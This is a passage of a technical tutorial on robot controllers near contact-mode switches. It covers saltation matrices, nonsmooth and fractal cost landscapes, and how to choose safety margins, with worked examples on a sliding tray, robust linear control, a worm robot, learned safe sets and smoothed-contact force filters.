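Ξ = R′ + (F⁺ − R′F⁻) c′ / (c′F⁻).

Here F⁻ and F⁺ are the rates of change of the state just before and just after the switch. R′ is the derivative of the rule that resets the state, and c′ is the derivative of the quantity that reaches zero at the switch, such as the gap. R′ alone does not account for the difference in the two balls' landing times, so it would give a height error of 1 mm and no velocity error. The second term corrects for that difference.

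The designer can follow an error through a whole motion by multiplying the saltation matrix by the ordinary error-growth matrices for the periods before and after the switch. In a motion that repeats, small errors die out if every eigenvalue of the product for one cycle has a magnitude below 1. The designer can use this test to check whether a walking gait with regular impacts is stable.

### Where the saltation matrix fails

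The calculation assumes that every nearby motion makes the same switches in the same order. Grazing breaks this assumption because some nearby motions miss the surface. A large coefficient (1 + e)(g/s) is a warning that the motion is close to grazing. The coefficient rises from 8.8 per second at an impact speed s of 2 m/s to 882 per second at 0.02 m/s, and it grows without bound as s approaches zero.

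When two feet are meant to land together, a small tilt decides which lands first. For such cases Kong and colleagues recommend the Bouligand derivative, which in effect combines the saltation matrices for each possible order of contacts. It gives a separate linear rule for each direction of error. But it can't describe a jump in the outcome, which Banjanin and Burden (2017), in *Nonsmooth optimal value and policy functions in mechanical systems*, note can happen when a rigid connection lets one foot's impact instantly change the other foot's velocity.

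The matrix also applies only to switches in the planned motion. If a load sticks throughout the plan, there is no switch to analyse, and the calculation does not show whether slightly lower friction would make it slide. The designer still has to search for the parameter values at which unplanned switches occur.

Simulating many noisy runs avoids assuming a fixed order of modes. *Path Integral Control for Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (Yu, Frias Franco and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that chooses commands from such runs, each of which switches mode whenever it meets a switching condition. A controller based on the saltation matrix guides the sampling, but the method calculates the effect of each switch directly.

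### Gradients near a boundary

Most learning algorithms improve a controller by following a gradient, the rate at which its total cost changes with its parameters. Near a mode boundary, this rate may not exist. Banjanin and Burden demonstrate this with a simulated two-legged robot. They varied the robot's initial tilt and calculated the best constant force or torque for each tilt. The value function gives the lowest achievable cost from each starting state.

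In the landing test, the legs pushed with different forces when only one foot was on the ground. At the initial tilt where both feet land together, the final tilt, the best command and the value function were continuous, but their slopes changed abruptly. In the take-off test, the controller increased the force in one leg when the other foot left the ground, which delayed the second foot's lift-off. Here the same three quantities jumped, although the cost formula was smooth.

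The gradients on the two sides of a kink differ, and at a jump the gradient on one side contains no information about the cost on the other. Although an algorithm would rarely test a state exactly on such a boundary, Banjanin and Burden point out that the boundaries get closer together as the number of contacts grows. When n contacts occur almost together in each of k cycles, they can divide the states into as many as (n!)ᵏ pieces. For four feet and three cycles, the maximum is 24³ = 13,824 pieces.

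A cost can be just as irregular without any contact. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, analyse systems with Lipschitz dynamics in which nearby motions separate exponentially. The total cost discounts the future, so that each step counts γ times as much as the one before. If motions separate at a rate λ per step that exceeds −log γ, the theory guarantees only that

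change in cost ≤ constant × (change in parameters)^(−log γ / λ).

An exponent of 1 gives an ordinary Lipschitz bound. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, the exponent is about 0.1, so halving a change in the controller's parameters reduces the bound by only 7%. The cost function can then be fractal, with new irregularities at every scale and no gradient to follow. With γ = 0.9 and the same λ, the Lipschitz bound holds.

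Wang, Herbert and Gao also propose a test. They add random changes of typical size σ to the controller's parameters and plot the variance of the cost against σ, both on logarithmic scales. A smooth cost gives a slope of about 2. A simulated inverted pendulum gave 1.98, and the acrobot, a two-link pendulum, gave about 0.86. A one-legged hopper also gave a slope far below 2, but the experiment does not separate the effect of its contacts from that of chaos. These costs covered only 1,000 steps, and a finite sum of smooth costs has a gradient, but in practice that gradient can vary so rapidly that following it is useless.

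This test can't identify a mode boundary on its own. At a grazing boundary, a cost proportional to impact speed would give a slope of 1, close to the acrobot's result, even though the acrobot makes no contact. At a jump, the slope would be 0. Tracking the quantity that triggers the switch is a better way to find the boundary. As the floor rises from 0 to 5 mm, the swinging foot's clearance falls steadily from 5 mm to zero, but its impact speed stays at zero and so doesn't show that the boundary is near.

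### When a switch is harmless

Some contacts reduce uncertainty. If a foot descends at 0.5 m/s and is 3 mm too high, it lands 6 ms late but still ends at floor level with no vertical velocity, provided it doesn't bounce. Kong and colleagues show that such an impact removes errors perpendicular to the surface but keeps position errors along it. If the foot is also moving forward at 0.2 m/s, the delay makes it land 1.2 mm further on. A robot can deliberately press a part against a wall to remove uncertainty about the part's distance from it.

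Other switches leave small errors unchanged because their saltation matrix is the identity matrix. This happens when a foot lifts off while the commands stay the same, and during slipping when the two friction coefficients are equal. Banjanin and Burden add that without dry friction, the cost is generally smooth for motions whose contacts begin and end at separate times.

A kink can also be harmless for a safety margin. In the landing test, the final tilt has a different slope on each side of the boundary but no jump, so the steeper slope gives a usable Lipschitz constant nearby. Lift-off is normally gentle too, but in the take-off test the controller created a jump by changing the force in the remaining leg when one foot left the ground. The designer should check whether a controller's commands depend on the contact mode before treating any switch as harmless.

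## Choose a margin and measure the performance it costs

Once the designer knows where the mode boundaries are, a sweep gives the price of staying away from them:

1. Pick the margin to vary, and start from zero.
2. At each value, redesign the controller and record its nominal performance.
3. At the same value, find the worst outcome over the expected range of parameters.
4. Plot both results against the margin, and look for values where either changes abruptly.
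5. Choose a margin that covers the expected range, then check that a slightly different value would not be much worse.

A designer can also derive a margin from a bound on the error in predicted contact force, or certify one from running data, but neither calculation includes the performance lost to the margin.

### The price of the tray's margin

At acceleration A, each half of a trip of length d takes √(d/A), so

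trip time = 2√(d/A).

The margin is a margin to the mode boundary: the percentage by which the tray's acceleration stays below the design slip limit of 4.9 m/s². Over 1 m, the sweep gives:

| Margin | Acceleration | Trip time | Lowest static friction without a slip | Slide if the box does slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.90 m/s² | 0.90 s | 0.50 | 33 cm |
| 10% | 4.41 m/s² | 0.95 s | 0.45 | 29 cm |
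| 20% | 3.92 m/s² | 1.01 s | 0.40 | 23 cm |
| 30% | 3.43 m/s² | 1.08 s | 0.35 | 17 cm |
| 40% | 2.94 m/s² | 1.17 s | 0.30 | 9 cm |
| 50% | 2.45 m/s² | 1.28 s | 0.25 | 0 |

The slip limit is proportional to static friction, so a 20% margin prevents slipping if friction falls by up to 20%, and a 50% margin prevents it if friction falls by up to 50%. If friction falls by 15%, the box slides 29 cm with a 10% margin and stays put with a 20% margin.

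The last column assumes a sliding friction of 0.25, which accelerates a slipping box at B = 2.45 m/s². On a 1 m trip the box slides ½(1 − B/A) metres before braking starts and (A − B)²/(2A(A + B)) metres more before the tray slows to its speed. The sum simplifies to

greatest slide = (A − B)/(A + B) metres.

A larger margin therefore makes a slip less likely and shortens any slide that occurs. At 50%, sliding friction alone can accelerate the box as fast as the tray, so a slip that starts with a bump doesn't grow. At 20%, a bump that breaks the box loose can cause a long slide even if static friction is at its design value.

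Trip time increases gradually with the margin. Each extra percentage point adds about 4.5 ms near zero margin and about 13 ms near 50%. The outcome, however, changes abruptly where the margin equals the true loss of friction, so the choice of margin depends mostly on how low friction might go.

Suppose tests give a static friction of 0.42 to 0.55 on clean trays and as little as 0.37 on dusty ones. A 26% margin would put the slip limit exactly at 0.37, while a 28% margin puts it at 0.36 and gives a trip time of 1.06 s, about 0.05 s longer than with a 20% margin.

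If nobody knows the lowest friction, the designer can compare the time a larger margin adds with the time it saves. Raising the margin from 20% to 30% adds 0.07 s to every trip. If a dropped box takes 60 s to pick up, the larger margin saves time overall when it prevents more than one drop in about 860 trips. It does so if friction falls between 0.35 and 0.40 on more than 0.12% of trips and the box would otherwise slip and drop each time.

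These figures assume that the tray moves exactly as commanded. Objects on Heins and Schoellig's rigidly held tray slid well below the calculated slip limit, so a designer should repeat at least part of the sweep on the real machine.

### The price of robustness in a linear system

For the tray, the price of a margin follows from one formula. For a general linear system, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, prove bounds on the price. The state x follows

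next x = F x + G u + w + d,

where u is the command, w is random noise and d is a disturbance that an imaginary opponent chooses. F and G are fixed matrices. The cost is the long-run average of a quadratic penalty on the state plus a quadratic penalty on the command, so the controller should keep x near zero without large commands.

The nominal controller minimises this cost when there is no opponent. The robust controller minimises it against the worst d, but the opponent incurs a penalty of γ² times the squared size of d. A large γ penalises disturbances so heavily that the robust controller is almost the same as the nominal one. A smaller γ gives a more robust controller, down to a limit below which no controller can keep the cost finite.

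Lee and colleagues then run both controllers without the opponent and compare their costs. The difference is what the user pays for robustness when conditions are as assumed. For γ above a certain threshold, they prove that

extra nominal cost ≤ constant × σ² / (γ⁴ ν).

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and the constant depends on other properties of the system. ν is the smallest singular value of the controllability gramian, a matrix that measures how far commands of limited total energy can move the state in each direction. If ν is small, the commands can hardly move the state in at least one direction.

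The fourth power of γ comes from two steps. The controller's gains, the factors by which it multiplies the state to get a command, change by an amount roughly proportional to 1/γ². The nominal controller already has the lowest nominal cost, so a small change in its gains raises that cost only in proportion to the square of the change. A little robustness therefore raises the nominal cost very little, but each further increase in robustness raises it more.

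A system with one state shows why poor controllability makes robustness dear. Let

next x = x + b u + w + d,

with a cost of x² + u² and a noise variance of 1. The controller sets u to minus a gain times x. Solving the equations in the paper for γ² = 10 gives:

| Effect of the command, b | Nominal gain | Robust gain | Nominal controller's cost | Robust controller's cost | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
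| 1 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 1.618 | 1.625 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.06 | 2.56 | 2.73 | 6.6% |

Halving b halves the effect of each command and cuts the gramian to a quarter. To resist the same opponent, the controller then has to raise its gain by 36% instead of 8%, so it gives larger commands at every step, even without the opponent. With b = 1, raising γ² from 10 to 20 cuts the extra cost from 0.0070 to 0.0016, close to the factor of 4 in the bound.

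Lee and colleagues found the same trend in a simulated system where the command changes a velocity and the velocity changes a position. The less each unit of velocity moved the position, the larger the gap between the two controllers' costs. They also prove a lower bound on the extra cost, and this bound grows with how easily disturbances can move the system's state under the nominal controller. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also covers systems whose state the controller must estimate from noisy measurements. In those simulations, weak commands and poor measurements together made the trade-off more severe.

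This analysis assumes linear dynamics with fixed F and G, so it predicts that the extra cost varies smoothly with γ, with no sudden jump. A linear model of the tray would treat the box as fixed to it, and nothing in the model would change at a static friction of 0.40. The result helps show which motions add a lot to the cost when protected within one contact mode, but the designer has to find the mode boundary separately.

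### A margin with a cliff in its cost

When a machine's motion depends on switching modes, the performance lost to a safety margin can jump. *Dynamic Modeling and Robust Gait Optimization of a Compliant Worm Robot* (Zhou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports such a jump for a soft robot that crawls through a corrugated pipe. Flexible fins at both its ends catch in the pipe's grooves, which are 17.3 mm apart, and pass over the ridges more easily in one direction than in the other. As the body shortens and lengthens, one end holds while the other moves forward. In the model, a fin re-anchors in the next groove once its end of the body has moved more than 17.5 mm from the current anchoring position.

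Unlike the tray, which has to stay short of its mode boundary, the worm has to cross one to move at all. An optimizer using the model without a margin tends to choose gaits that only just cross it. If the real threshold is slightly higher than the modeled one, the fin stays in its old groove. Zhou and colleagues add a margin to the threshold in the model. With a margin of 3.4 mm, a fin in the model re-anchors only after moving 20.9 mm, so the optimizer has to find gaits that move it that far.

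To choose this value, they tried a range of margins and searched at each one for the gait with the lowest cost of transport, which is the energy used per unit of weight and distance. The lowest cost of transport rose abruptly beyond about 3.4 mm, so they set the margin there.

A likely reason for the jump is that the anchoring positions move by whole grooves. The search limited the commanded stroke to 90 mm. If a higher threshold reduced the best available gait from three grooves per cycle to two, the robot would travel a third less distance per cycle. With the same energy per cycle, its cost of transport would rise by half. The paper reports the jump but does not test an explanation.

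A margin chosen at the cliff leaves little room for error in the cliff's position. The model uses only the sum of threshold and margin, so the cliff is at a total of 20.9 mm. Zhou and colleagues obtained the 17.5 mm threshold by fitting the model to the robot's recorded motion. If the true threshold were 18.0 mm, 3% higher, the cliff would be at a margin of 2.9 mm. The gait they chose should still work, because it would clear the true threshold by 2.9 mm. But a designer who corrected the threshold and kept the 3.4 mm margin would have a total of 21.4 mm, which is past the cliff, where performance is worse.

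Errors in the drive can also use up the margin. In the fitted model, a slow 90 mm stroke changes the body's length by only about 70 mm because the cable has slack. A 5% loss of that 70 mm is 3.5 mm, about the size of the whole margin.

The designer can allow for this by repeating the sweep with the fitted parameters at both ends of their plausible ranges and choosing a margin below the earliest cliff. If that margin is too small to cover the expected variation in the threshold, the designer has to accept worse performance or change the machine, for example by giving it a longer stroke.

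Zhou and colleagues tested the lowest-power gait, the fastest gait, and one in between on the real robot, all with the 3.4 mm margin. The measured speeds and powers roughly followed the predicted trade-off. They did not test a gait designed without the margin or one designed beyond the cliff, so the experiment supports the model but can't show how much the margin helped or where the real robot's cliff is.

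These gaits are also optimized rather than learned. The search varied only stroke and frequency in a model with fitted parameters. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning would need a separate training run for each margin, and small differences in training can change the reward substantially, as in Block and colleagues' experiment. One run per margin could therefore hide a sharp drop in performance or produce a false one, so the designer should train several controllers at each margin.

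### Margins on a learned safe set

Sweeping a margin is cheaper if it can be applied after training. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, do this with a neural network that represents the safe set of a robot arm. The network takes the arm's joint angles and direction of motion, and estimates the highest joint speed from which the arm can still stop without hitting anything. The controller accepts a state as safe if

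joint speed ≤ (1 − α) × estimated highest speed.

The margin α allows for the network's errors. With α = 30%, the arm may use only 70% of the speed that the network predicts is safe. This is a margin on the outcome, because it keeps the arm below the speed at which a collision becomes unavoidable.

The controllers in the comparison use model predictive control, which means that they plan a short way ahead, carry out the first step and plan again. In the sweep of α, each plan covered 45 steps of 5 ms. The controllers differ in where the plan must meet the safe set:

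- A conventional version asks for the last planned state to be in the set, but accepts a violation at a penalty.
- A stricter version requires the last state to be in the set.
- The receding-constraint version requires some state along the plan to be in the set. As the arm approaches that state, the controller tries to find a later one that also qualifies.
- The parallel version tries the requirement at every step of the plan and uses the solution that meets it furthest ahead.

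The last three also have a safe abort. If the controller can't find a new plan that meets the requirement, it follows the last good one and then brings the arm to a stop. For comparison, Lunardi and colleagues included a controller that doesn't use the learned set and requires every plan to end at rest.

Each controller made 400 simulated attempts to move an arm to a target close to a ball and the ground. An attempt failed if the arm reached a joint limit or its tip hit an obstacle. The performance loss measures tracking error and effort relative to the best achievable values for the whole task.

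| Controller | Failures | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers with a learned set, as α increases | Fall for those with a safe abort | Rises from about 15% to about 18% |
| Receding-constraint version, α above 30% | Under 2% | At most about 18% |
| Every plan ends at rest | None | Over 30% |

Here performance falls gradually as α increases, mainly because a larger α triggers more safe aborts, in which the arm stops well short of the target and has to start again. Raising α from 0 to just over 30% therefore seems worthwhile, unless even a few failures in 400 attempts are too many. In that case, an alternative is to end every plan at rest, which was safer in these simulations but reduced performance by nearly twice as much.

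The figures for lost performance exclude any starting position from which at least one controller failed. This makes the comparison between controllers fair, but probably removes many of the hardest starts, where a large margin might reduce performance more.

A margin on the network's output doesn't cover every error. In a second set of simulations, Lunardi and colleagues randomly changed the masses and other inertial properties of the arm's links by up to 10%. They kept α at 20% and added separate margins on the joint limits and the distance to obstacles. Larger margins again gave fewer failures. With small margins, the receding-constraint and parallel versions failed about 10% less often than the versions that constrain only the end of the plan.

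These added margins would normally change the safe set, so the network would need retraining for each value. Generating its training data had already taken about 72 hours. Lunardi and colleagues avoided this by keeping the same controller and loosening the limits in the simulator. The same method would work for the box, by testing one controller on trays with different amounts of room.

The arm's task involved avoiding contact, so the sweep does not include a switch from sticking to sliding or a missed foothold. Lunardi and colleagues name legged robots as a next step, but write that the problems of non-smooth contact "seem harder to overcome". They ran the receding-constraint version on the physical arm without a violation, but did not compare margins there.

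### Lowering the price with a better controller

A large performance loss from robustness can come from the type of controller as well as from the machine. In *Convex Controller Synthesis for Robot Contact* (Pham and Pham, 2019), for example, an industrial arm slid a tool over foam, hard paper, steel, aluminium and carton while pressing down with 5 N. The stiffness ranged from 3 N/mm for foam to 80 N/mm for steel, and the controller had no advance information about which surface came next.

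The same small movement changes the force 27 times as much on steel as on foam. Suppose a simple controller moves the tool at a speed proportional to the force error. If it corrects errors with a time constant of 0.17 s on foam, its time constant on steel is 0.17 × 3/80 = 0.006 s. The arm responds to commands after a 36 ms delay, so the controller keeps responding to errors it has already corrected, and the force oscillates. Slowing the controller to a time constant of 0.1 s on steel makes it stable, but its time constant on foam is then 2.7 s.

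When Pham and Pham tuned a conventional controller for a fast response on foam, it became unstable on steel and aluminium. Another, which they tuned for stability on steel, responded so slowly that the tool lost contact when the surface dropped.

They instead searched by computer over a very broad class of linear controllers for the one with the best response at the stiffness of foam, subject to stability at every stiffness up to 100 N/mm. They did not require equally good performance on every surface, which would have meant giving up more performance. The resulting controller held 5 N on every surface except during brief transitions, and performed about as well at the design stiffness as the hand-tuned controllers.

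The conventional controllers had only a few numbers to tune, so gaining stability slowed them much more. Before accepting a large margin, a designer should therefore check whether a more flexible controller gives the same protection with less loss of speed. Pham and Pham still expect an "unavoidable trade-off" when the required range of stiffness is wide enough.

The stability condition treats contact as a linear spring with unknown but fixed stiffness. It does not cover the tool's transitions from one surface to the next. During those transitions, the tool briefly lost contact, and the force overshot sharply when the tool landed on the stiff materials.

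## Allow for the error of a model that smooths over contact

A safety margin computed from a model is only as reliable as the model is at the mode boundary, and many models used in control have no jump there. A neural network fitted to measurements tends to smooth over the jump, and gradient-based planners often deliberately replace the contact rules with smooth ones. In both cases, the designer needs an extra margin to cover the difference between the smooth model and the real contact.

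Pfrommer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a point mass that starts 1 m above the ground. A network predicts the mass's velocity after one second from its starting velocity. If the mass starts upwards at just over 3.9 m/s, it is still in the air after one second and falling at 5.9 m/s. If it starts any slower, it has landed and its velocity is zero. After training on 20 noisy examples, the network predicted a gradual change between the two outcomes and also predicted positions well below the ground.

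Suppose such a network spreads the jump of 5.9 m/s over starting velocities from 3.7 to 4.1 m/s. Its slope there is about 5.9/0.4 = 15. If the starting velocity is uncertain by 0.01 m/s, the usual margin of L × D is 15 × 0.01 = 0.15 m/s, although the true result can change by 5.9 m/s. The margin would cover the jump only if the network fit the whole change into a range of starting velocities as narrow as the uncertainty, 0.01 m/s.

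More careful training does not easily fix this. Many different networks fit the same data about equally well. Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) explain in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* that common training methods tend to pick the smoothest. On other problems this helps, because a smooth curve is less likely to reproduce noise in the data.

Planners smooth contact for a different reason, which is to get a usable gradient. If a robot's finger is 1 cm from a box, moving it by another millimetre has no effect on the box, so the gradient is zero and doesn't indicate which way to move. In a smoothed model, the finger pushes weakly on the box even from a distance, and the push grows as the finger approaches. Random variation has a similar effect in reinforcement learning, because some runs touch the box by accident. *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation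 via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes* (Li and Chou, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the two kinds of smoothing are equivalent.

### What networks learned from a tumbling cube

In the main ContactNets experiment of 2020, Pfrommer and colleagues tossed a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden surface, tracked it with three cameras and kept 570 tosses. They compared two ways of learning the contact forces. A conventional network predicted the total contact force directly from the cube's state. ContactNets learned the friction and the gap between the cube and the surface, and a solver computed the forces from these using the complementarity rule and Coulomb's friction limit. The gap is a smooth function, so a network can fit it well, and the solver produces the abrupt change in force at contact.

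A small error in the learned ground height can change a predicted velocity abruptly, so training also had to avoid this jump. The method searched for the contact forces that best explained each recorded motion, penalising forces that acted across a gap, allowed penetration or did not oppose sliding. This made the training loss smooth.

The conventional network predicted that the cube would sink into the surface by more than 20% of its width on average, and more data hardly helped. That error is over 2 cm, more than twice the gap if a designer used the network to plan a 1 cm clearance. The ContactNets version that described the cube by its corners averaged just under 2% of the width. Trained on 32 tosses, it also predicted rotation better than the conventional network trained on 256. Both methods started with a correct model of the cube's free flight, so the difference comes from how they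 represented contact. But ContactNets assumes rigid bodies that don't bounce, which suited this cube.

Parmar and colleagues then isolated the effect of stiffness by simulating a similar cube on ground of three stiffnesses, and they tuned the networks separately for each. Their baseline was the exact simulator, started from the same noisy measurements as the networks.

| Ground | Deepest penetration, on average | Exact simulator's squared error over one step |
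|---|---|---|
| Soft | 40 mm | 0.003 |
| Medium | 26 mm | 0.011 |
| Hard | 12 mm | 0.084 |

Noise therefore makes stiff contact harder to predict even with a perfect model. But noise explained only about half of the networks' training error on hard ground, and the unexplained error was nearly ten times as large there as on soft ground. Going from 50 to 5,000 training runs reduced the gap between training and test error more than 100-fold on soft and medium ground, but less than 10-fold on hard ground. Over 50 steps, or about a third of a second, networks trained on 5,000 hard-ground runs still did worse than networks trained on 50 soft-ground runs.

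Even the hard setting, which was close to the simulator's default, was far softer than a real cube on a table. The results therefore probably understate the difficulty for rigid objects, although the study includes no hardware tests.

Networks with a memory of the last 16 states predicted single steps better than networks without one but did worse over 50 steps on hard ground, so a margin based on one-step error may not suit a longer plan. In a separate test with a falling point mass, Parmar and colleagues trained 100 networks at each of two stiffnesses. On the stiffer ground, the squared error was about five times as large and the variance between networks about four times as large. Disagreement between networks therefore gives some warning of a jump, but a margin set as a fixed multiple of that disagreement would cover slightly less of the error on stiffer ground.

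### Contact models from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the real cube tosses. *Neural Robot Dynamics* (2025) trains a network on 10,000 simulated tosses, fine-tunes it on 400 real ones, and compares the result with a network trained only on the real tosses. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) instead fits a physics simulator to the real tosses.

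Newer networks that represent contact explicitly can greatly reduce penetration. *WorldContact* (2026) simulates a robot handling shopping bags, and 0.35% of the cloth's contact area penetrated, compared with 10% to 25% for three earlier neural models trained on the same data. Cloth is much softer than an acrylic cube, so this result doesn't show that explicit contact solves the problem for stiff contact. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports that explicit contact information also lowers prediction error for robot manipulation, in simulation and on real data.

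For rigid bodies, *RiCo* (2026) gives its network the signed distance between nearby surfaces, which is negative where they overlap. This reduced penetration even when the accuracy of the predicted trajectories hardly changed. So a designer can't judge a contact model by trajectory error alone, and should calibrate a margin on clearance using clearance errors, or a margin on force using force errors. Low average penetration isn't enough for a worst-case guarantee, because a single large error can violate the guarantee.

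### A force limit with smoothed contact

A safety filter can use a smoothed model if its margin covers the model's error. In *Safety-Critical Control for Smoothed Implicit Contact Dynamics*, published in May 2026, Lee, Kim and Sloth develop such a filter to keep contact forces below a limit. They replace the rule that gap times force is zero with

gap × force = k,

where k is a small positive number. With k = 10⁻⁴ N·m, the model gives a force of 0.01 N at a gap of 10 mm and 0.25 N at 0.4 mm. A smaller k brings the curve closer to real contact, where the force is zero until the gap closes.

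The safety function is

h = force limit − contact force,

and the filter applies the usual CBF condition to it. The difficulty is that the force has no explicit formula in terms of the command. A solver has to find the force and the next position together. The filter therefore solves the contact equations once, for the command that the controller proposes, and calculates how fast the force changes with the command. It then uses a straight line:

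predicted force = force at the proposed command + slope × change in command.

With this approximation, the condition is linear in the command, and a standard optimizer can quickly find the closest command that satisfies it.

Suppose the limit is 0.25 N, the present force is 0.20 N and a = 0.95. Then h is 0.05 N and must stay at least 0.0025 N, so the next force may be at most 0.2475 N. If the proposed push would give 0.28 N and the slope is 0.8, the filter reduces the push by 0.0325/0.8 = 0.041 N. But because the true curve isn't straight, the reduced push could give 0.251 N, which is 0.0035 N more than predicted and over the limit.

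For a single flat contact, this error is always on the unsafe side. The smoothed force curve bends upwards as the push increases, so its tangent lies below it and the predicted force is too low. In more complicated systems, the prediction can be too low or too high.

The remedy is to tighten the condition by a fixed margin δ:

predicted next h ≥ (1 − a) × present h + δ.

If the true next h is below the prediction by no more than δ, the extra δ makes up for the difference and the true next h meets the original condition, just as with L × D. So if the force is within its limit now and a is no more than 1, the force will also be within its limit at the next step. In the example, δ = 0.004 N would lower the largest allowed prediction to 0.2435 N, so an error of up to 0.004 N would still leave the true force at or below 0.2475 N.

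Unlike L × D, δ comes from simulated runs near the force limit. Lee, Kim and Sloth suggest using either a high percentile of the observed shortfalls or the largest one. If δ is the 90th percentile, a tenth of the sampled shortfalls exceed it, and the proof does not apply at those steps. If δ is the largest observed shortfall, other runs could still exceed it.

### Why less smoothing is not always safer

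Reducing k makes the straight-line prediction more accurate, but it also changes the force and the commands that the filter lets through. The smallest k that the solver can handle may therefore not be the best choice.

Since gap × force = k, the force depends on how the gap responds to k. Let A be the percentage change in the gap for a 1% change in k. The force then changes by (1 − A)%, and since h falls when the force rises,

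rate of change of h with log k = force × (A − 1).

If A is below 1, reducing k lowers the force and increases h. If A is above 1, the gap shrinks faster than k, so the force rises and h falls. Take a limit of 0.25 N and a force of 0.20 N at k = 10⁻⁴ N·m, which means a gap of 0.5 mm. Halving k could have any of these effects:

| Gap after halving k | Force | Effect on h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 mm | 0.10 N | Increases |
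| 0.25 mm | 0.20 N | None |
| 0.19 mm | 0.26 N | Falls below zero |

For a box at rest, the force has to equal the weight whatever k is, so the gap is proportional to k and A is 1. Once the box moves and the filter changes the commands, A can be above or below 1. The identity therefore explains why a smaller k can reduce safety, but a designer still has to run simulations to find out whether it does. The identity also holds only for small changes in k, and only while the quantities vary smoothly and the predicted force stays at the filter's limit.

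Lee, Kim and Sloth tried 20 values of k from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ on four simulated systems. When a robot tipped a box over, the force stayed within its limit at small and large k but exceeded it near 10⁻⁴. When a robot pushed an object across a surface, h rose and fell repeatedly as k increased. For a one-legged hopper, h increased steadily with k, so more smoothing was safer throughout the range.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of which values of k are safe for a box moving vertically against the ground. Its analysis section describes a safe interval near k = 10⁻⁴, with violations at both smaller and larger values, while its results section describes violations in an intermediate band. In both accounts, safety doesn't improve steadily as k falls, but they imply opposite choices of k, so a designer should repeat the sweep before relying on either.

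To choose k, the method simulates runs that approach the force limit and compares low values of the predicted h with high values of the shortfall. It selects the k for which the predicted h exceeds the shortfall by the most, rejecting values at which the contact solver fails if others are available. The number of runs was small, with only eight ten-step runs per value of k for tipping the box.

### What the margin achieved in simulation

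With k and δ fixed beforehand, the tightened filter removed every force violation in the reported runs:

| System | Force limit | Peak force without a filter | Peak with the standard filter | Peak with δ | Violation rate, standard filter | Violation rate with δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box on the ground | 0.25 | 0.303 | 0.2502 | 0.2497 | 0.345 | 0 |
| Pushing | 0.245 | 0.325 | 0.2450 | 0.2450 | 0.260 | 0 |
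| Tipping a box | 0.9 | 1.089 | 0.903 | 0.885 | 0.053 | 0 |
| Hopper | 1.3 | 1.402 | 1.312 | 1.223 | 0.033 | 0 |

The standard filter had already removed most of the excess force. Its largest overshoot was 0.9% of the limit, on the hopper. In the pushing task, the overshoot was below 0.0001 despite a violation rate of 0.26. The extra margin matters most if the limit is strict, for example because an object breaks just above it.

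More surprisingly, adding δ to the standard filter improved performance on the tasks. The controller tipped the box over without a filter and with the δ filter, but not with the standard filter. The hopper moved forward without falling only with the δ filter. A gentler landing may have made the hopper easier to balance, though the study doesn't test this. The results come from deterministic simulations, so they don't show how often the margin would help if the starting position or the ground varied.

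For the hopper, the study also compares several values of δ:

| How δ was set | Peak force | Violation rate | Mean change to the intended command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.312 | 0.033 | 0.069 |
| 85th percentile of shortfalls | 1.271 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 90th percentile | 1.256 | 0 | 0.087 |
| Largest shortfall | 1.219 | 0 | 0.102 |

The largest margin increased the filter's changes to the command by nearly half. A margin set at the 85th percentile was enough to prevent violations and increased the changes by only 20%. In the pushing task, the 85th percentile left a violation rate of 0.02, and the 90th percentile eliminated violations with no visible increase in the changes. The size of these changes is a poor measure of lost performance, because the filter that changed the hopper's commands more was the one that completed the task. The designer should therefore measure task performance directly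 when choosing δ.

### From the smoothed model to real contact

The proof with δ covers the smoothed model. For real contact, the filter needs another margin, equal to the most by which the real force can exceed the smoothed one. Lee, Kim and Sloth derive a bound from momentum. Over a time step T, a difference in force changes the velocity of a mass m by that difference times T/m. If the velocities after contact in both models stay within a range of width R, the forces differ by at most

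m R / T.

For a 0.01 kg box with an assumed time step of 10 ms and a velocity range of 0.1 m/s, this margin is 0.1 N, or 40% of a 0.25 N limit. Halving the time step doubles the margin. The study neither calculated nor tested this margin for its four systems, so its results don't yet show that the filter keeps real contact forces within their limits.

For slow motion, Li and Chou prove a much tighter bound on the error in position. A simple case shows how it works. Suppose that without contact, a body held by a spring of stiffness K would finish the next step with a gap c, where a negative c means overlap. If the contact moves it to a gap x, the contact force is K(x − c). The smoothed rule then gives

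K(x − c)x = k, so x = ½(c + √(c² + 4k/K)).

The real gap is c if c is positive, and zero otherwise. The smoothed gap is always larger, and the difference is greatest at the mode boundary, c = 0, where it equals √(k/K). With K = 1,000 N/m and k = 10⁻⁴ N·m, the difference is 0.32 mm at the boundary but only 0.02 mm at c = ±5 mm. Making k 100 times smaller reduces the greatest difference only by a factor of 10.

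Li and Chou's theorem gives the error without solving the real contact equations:

real next state = smoothed next state − w × k × (rate of change of the smoothed state with k),

where w is between 1 and 2. In the spring example, w is 2 at the boundary and approaches 1 far from it. With several contacts, each has its own w, and the proof assumes that a force at one contact doesn't move the others. In a numerical check, the bound still held when the contacts affected each other moderately.

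The planner uses this bound to compute a tube around the planned motion, and chooses the plan and the feedback together so that the whole tube stays within the constraints. It can't just correct for the average error, because the corrected curve has zero or negative slopes in places, which would lead it to choose poor plans.

Li and Chou compared this planner with an earlier one that also used smoothed contact but had no error bound. In 1,000 simulated runs, two robot arms had to move a bucket to a target:

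| Planner | Runs that violated a constraint | Average position error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No error bound | 3.1% | 15.2 cm |
| No error bound, with replanning | 1.2% | 15.6 cm |
| With the error bound | 0 | 14.5 cm |

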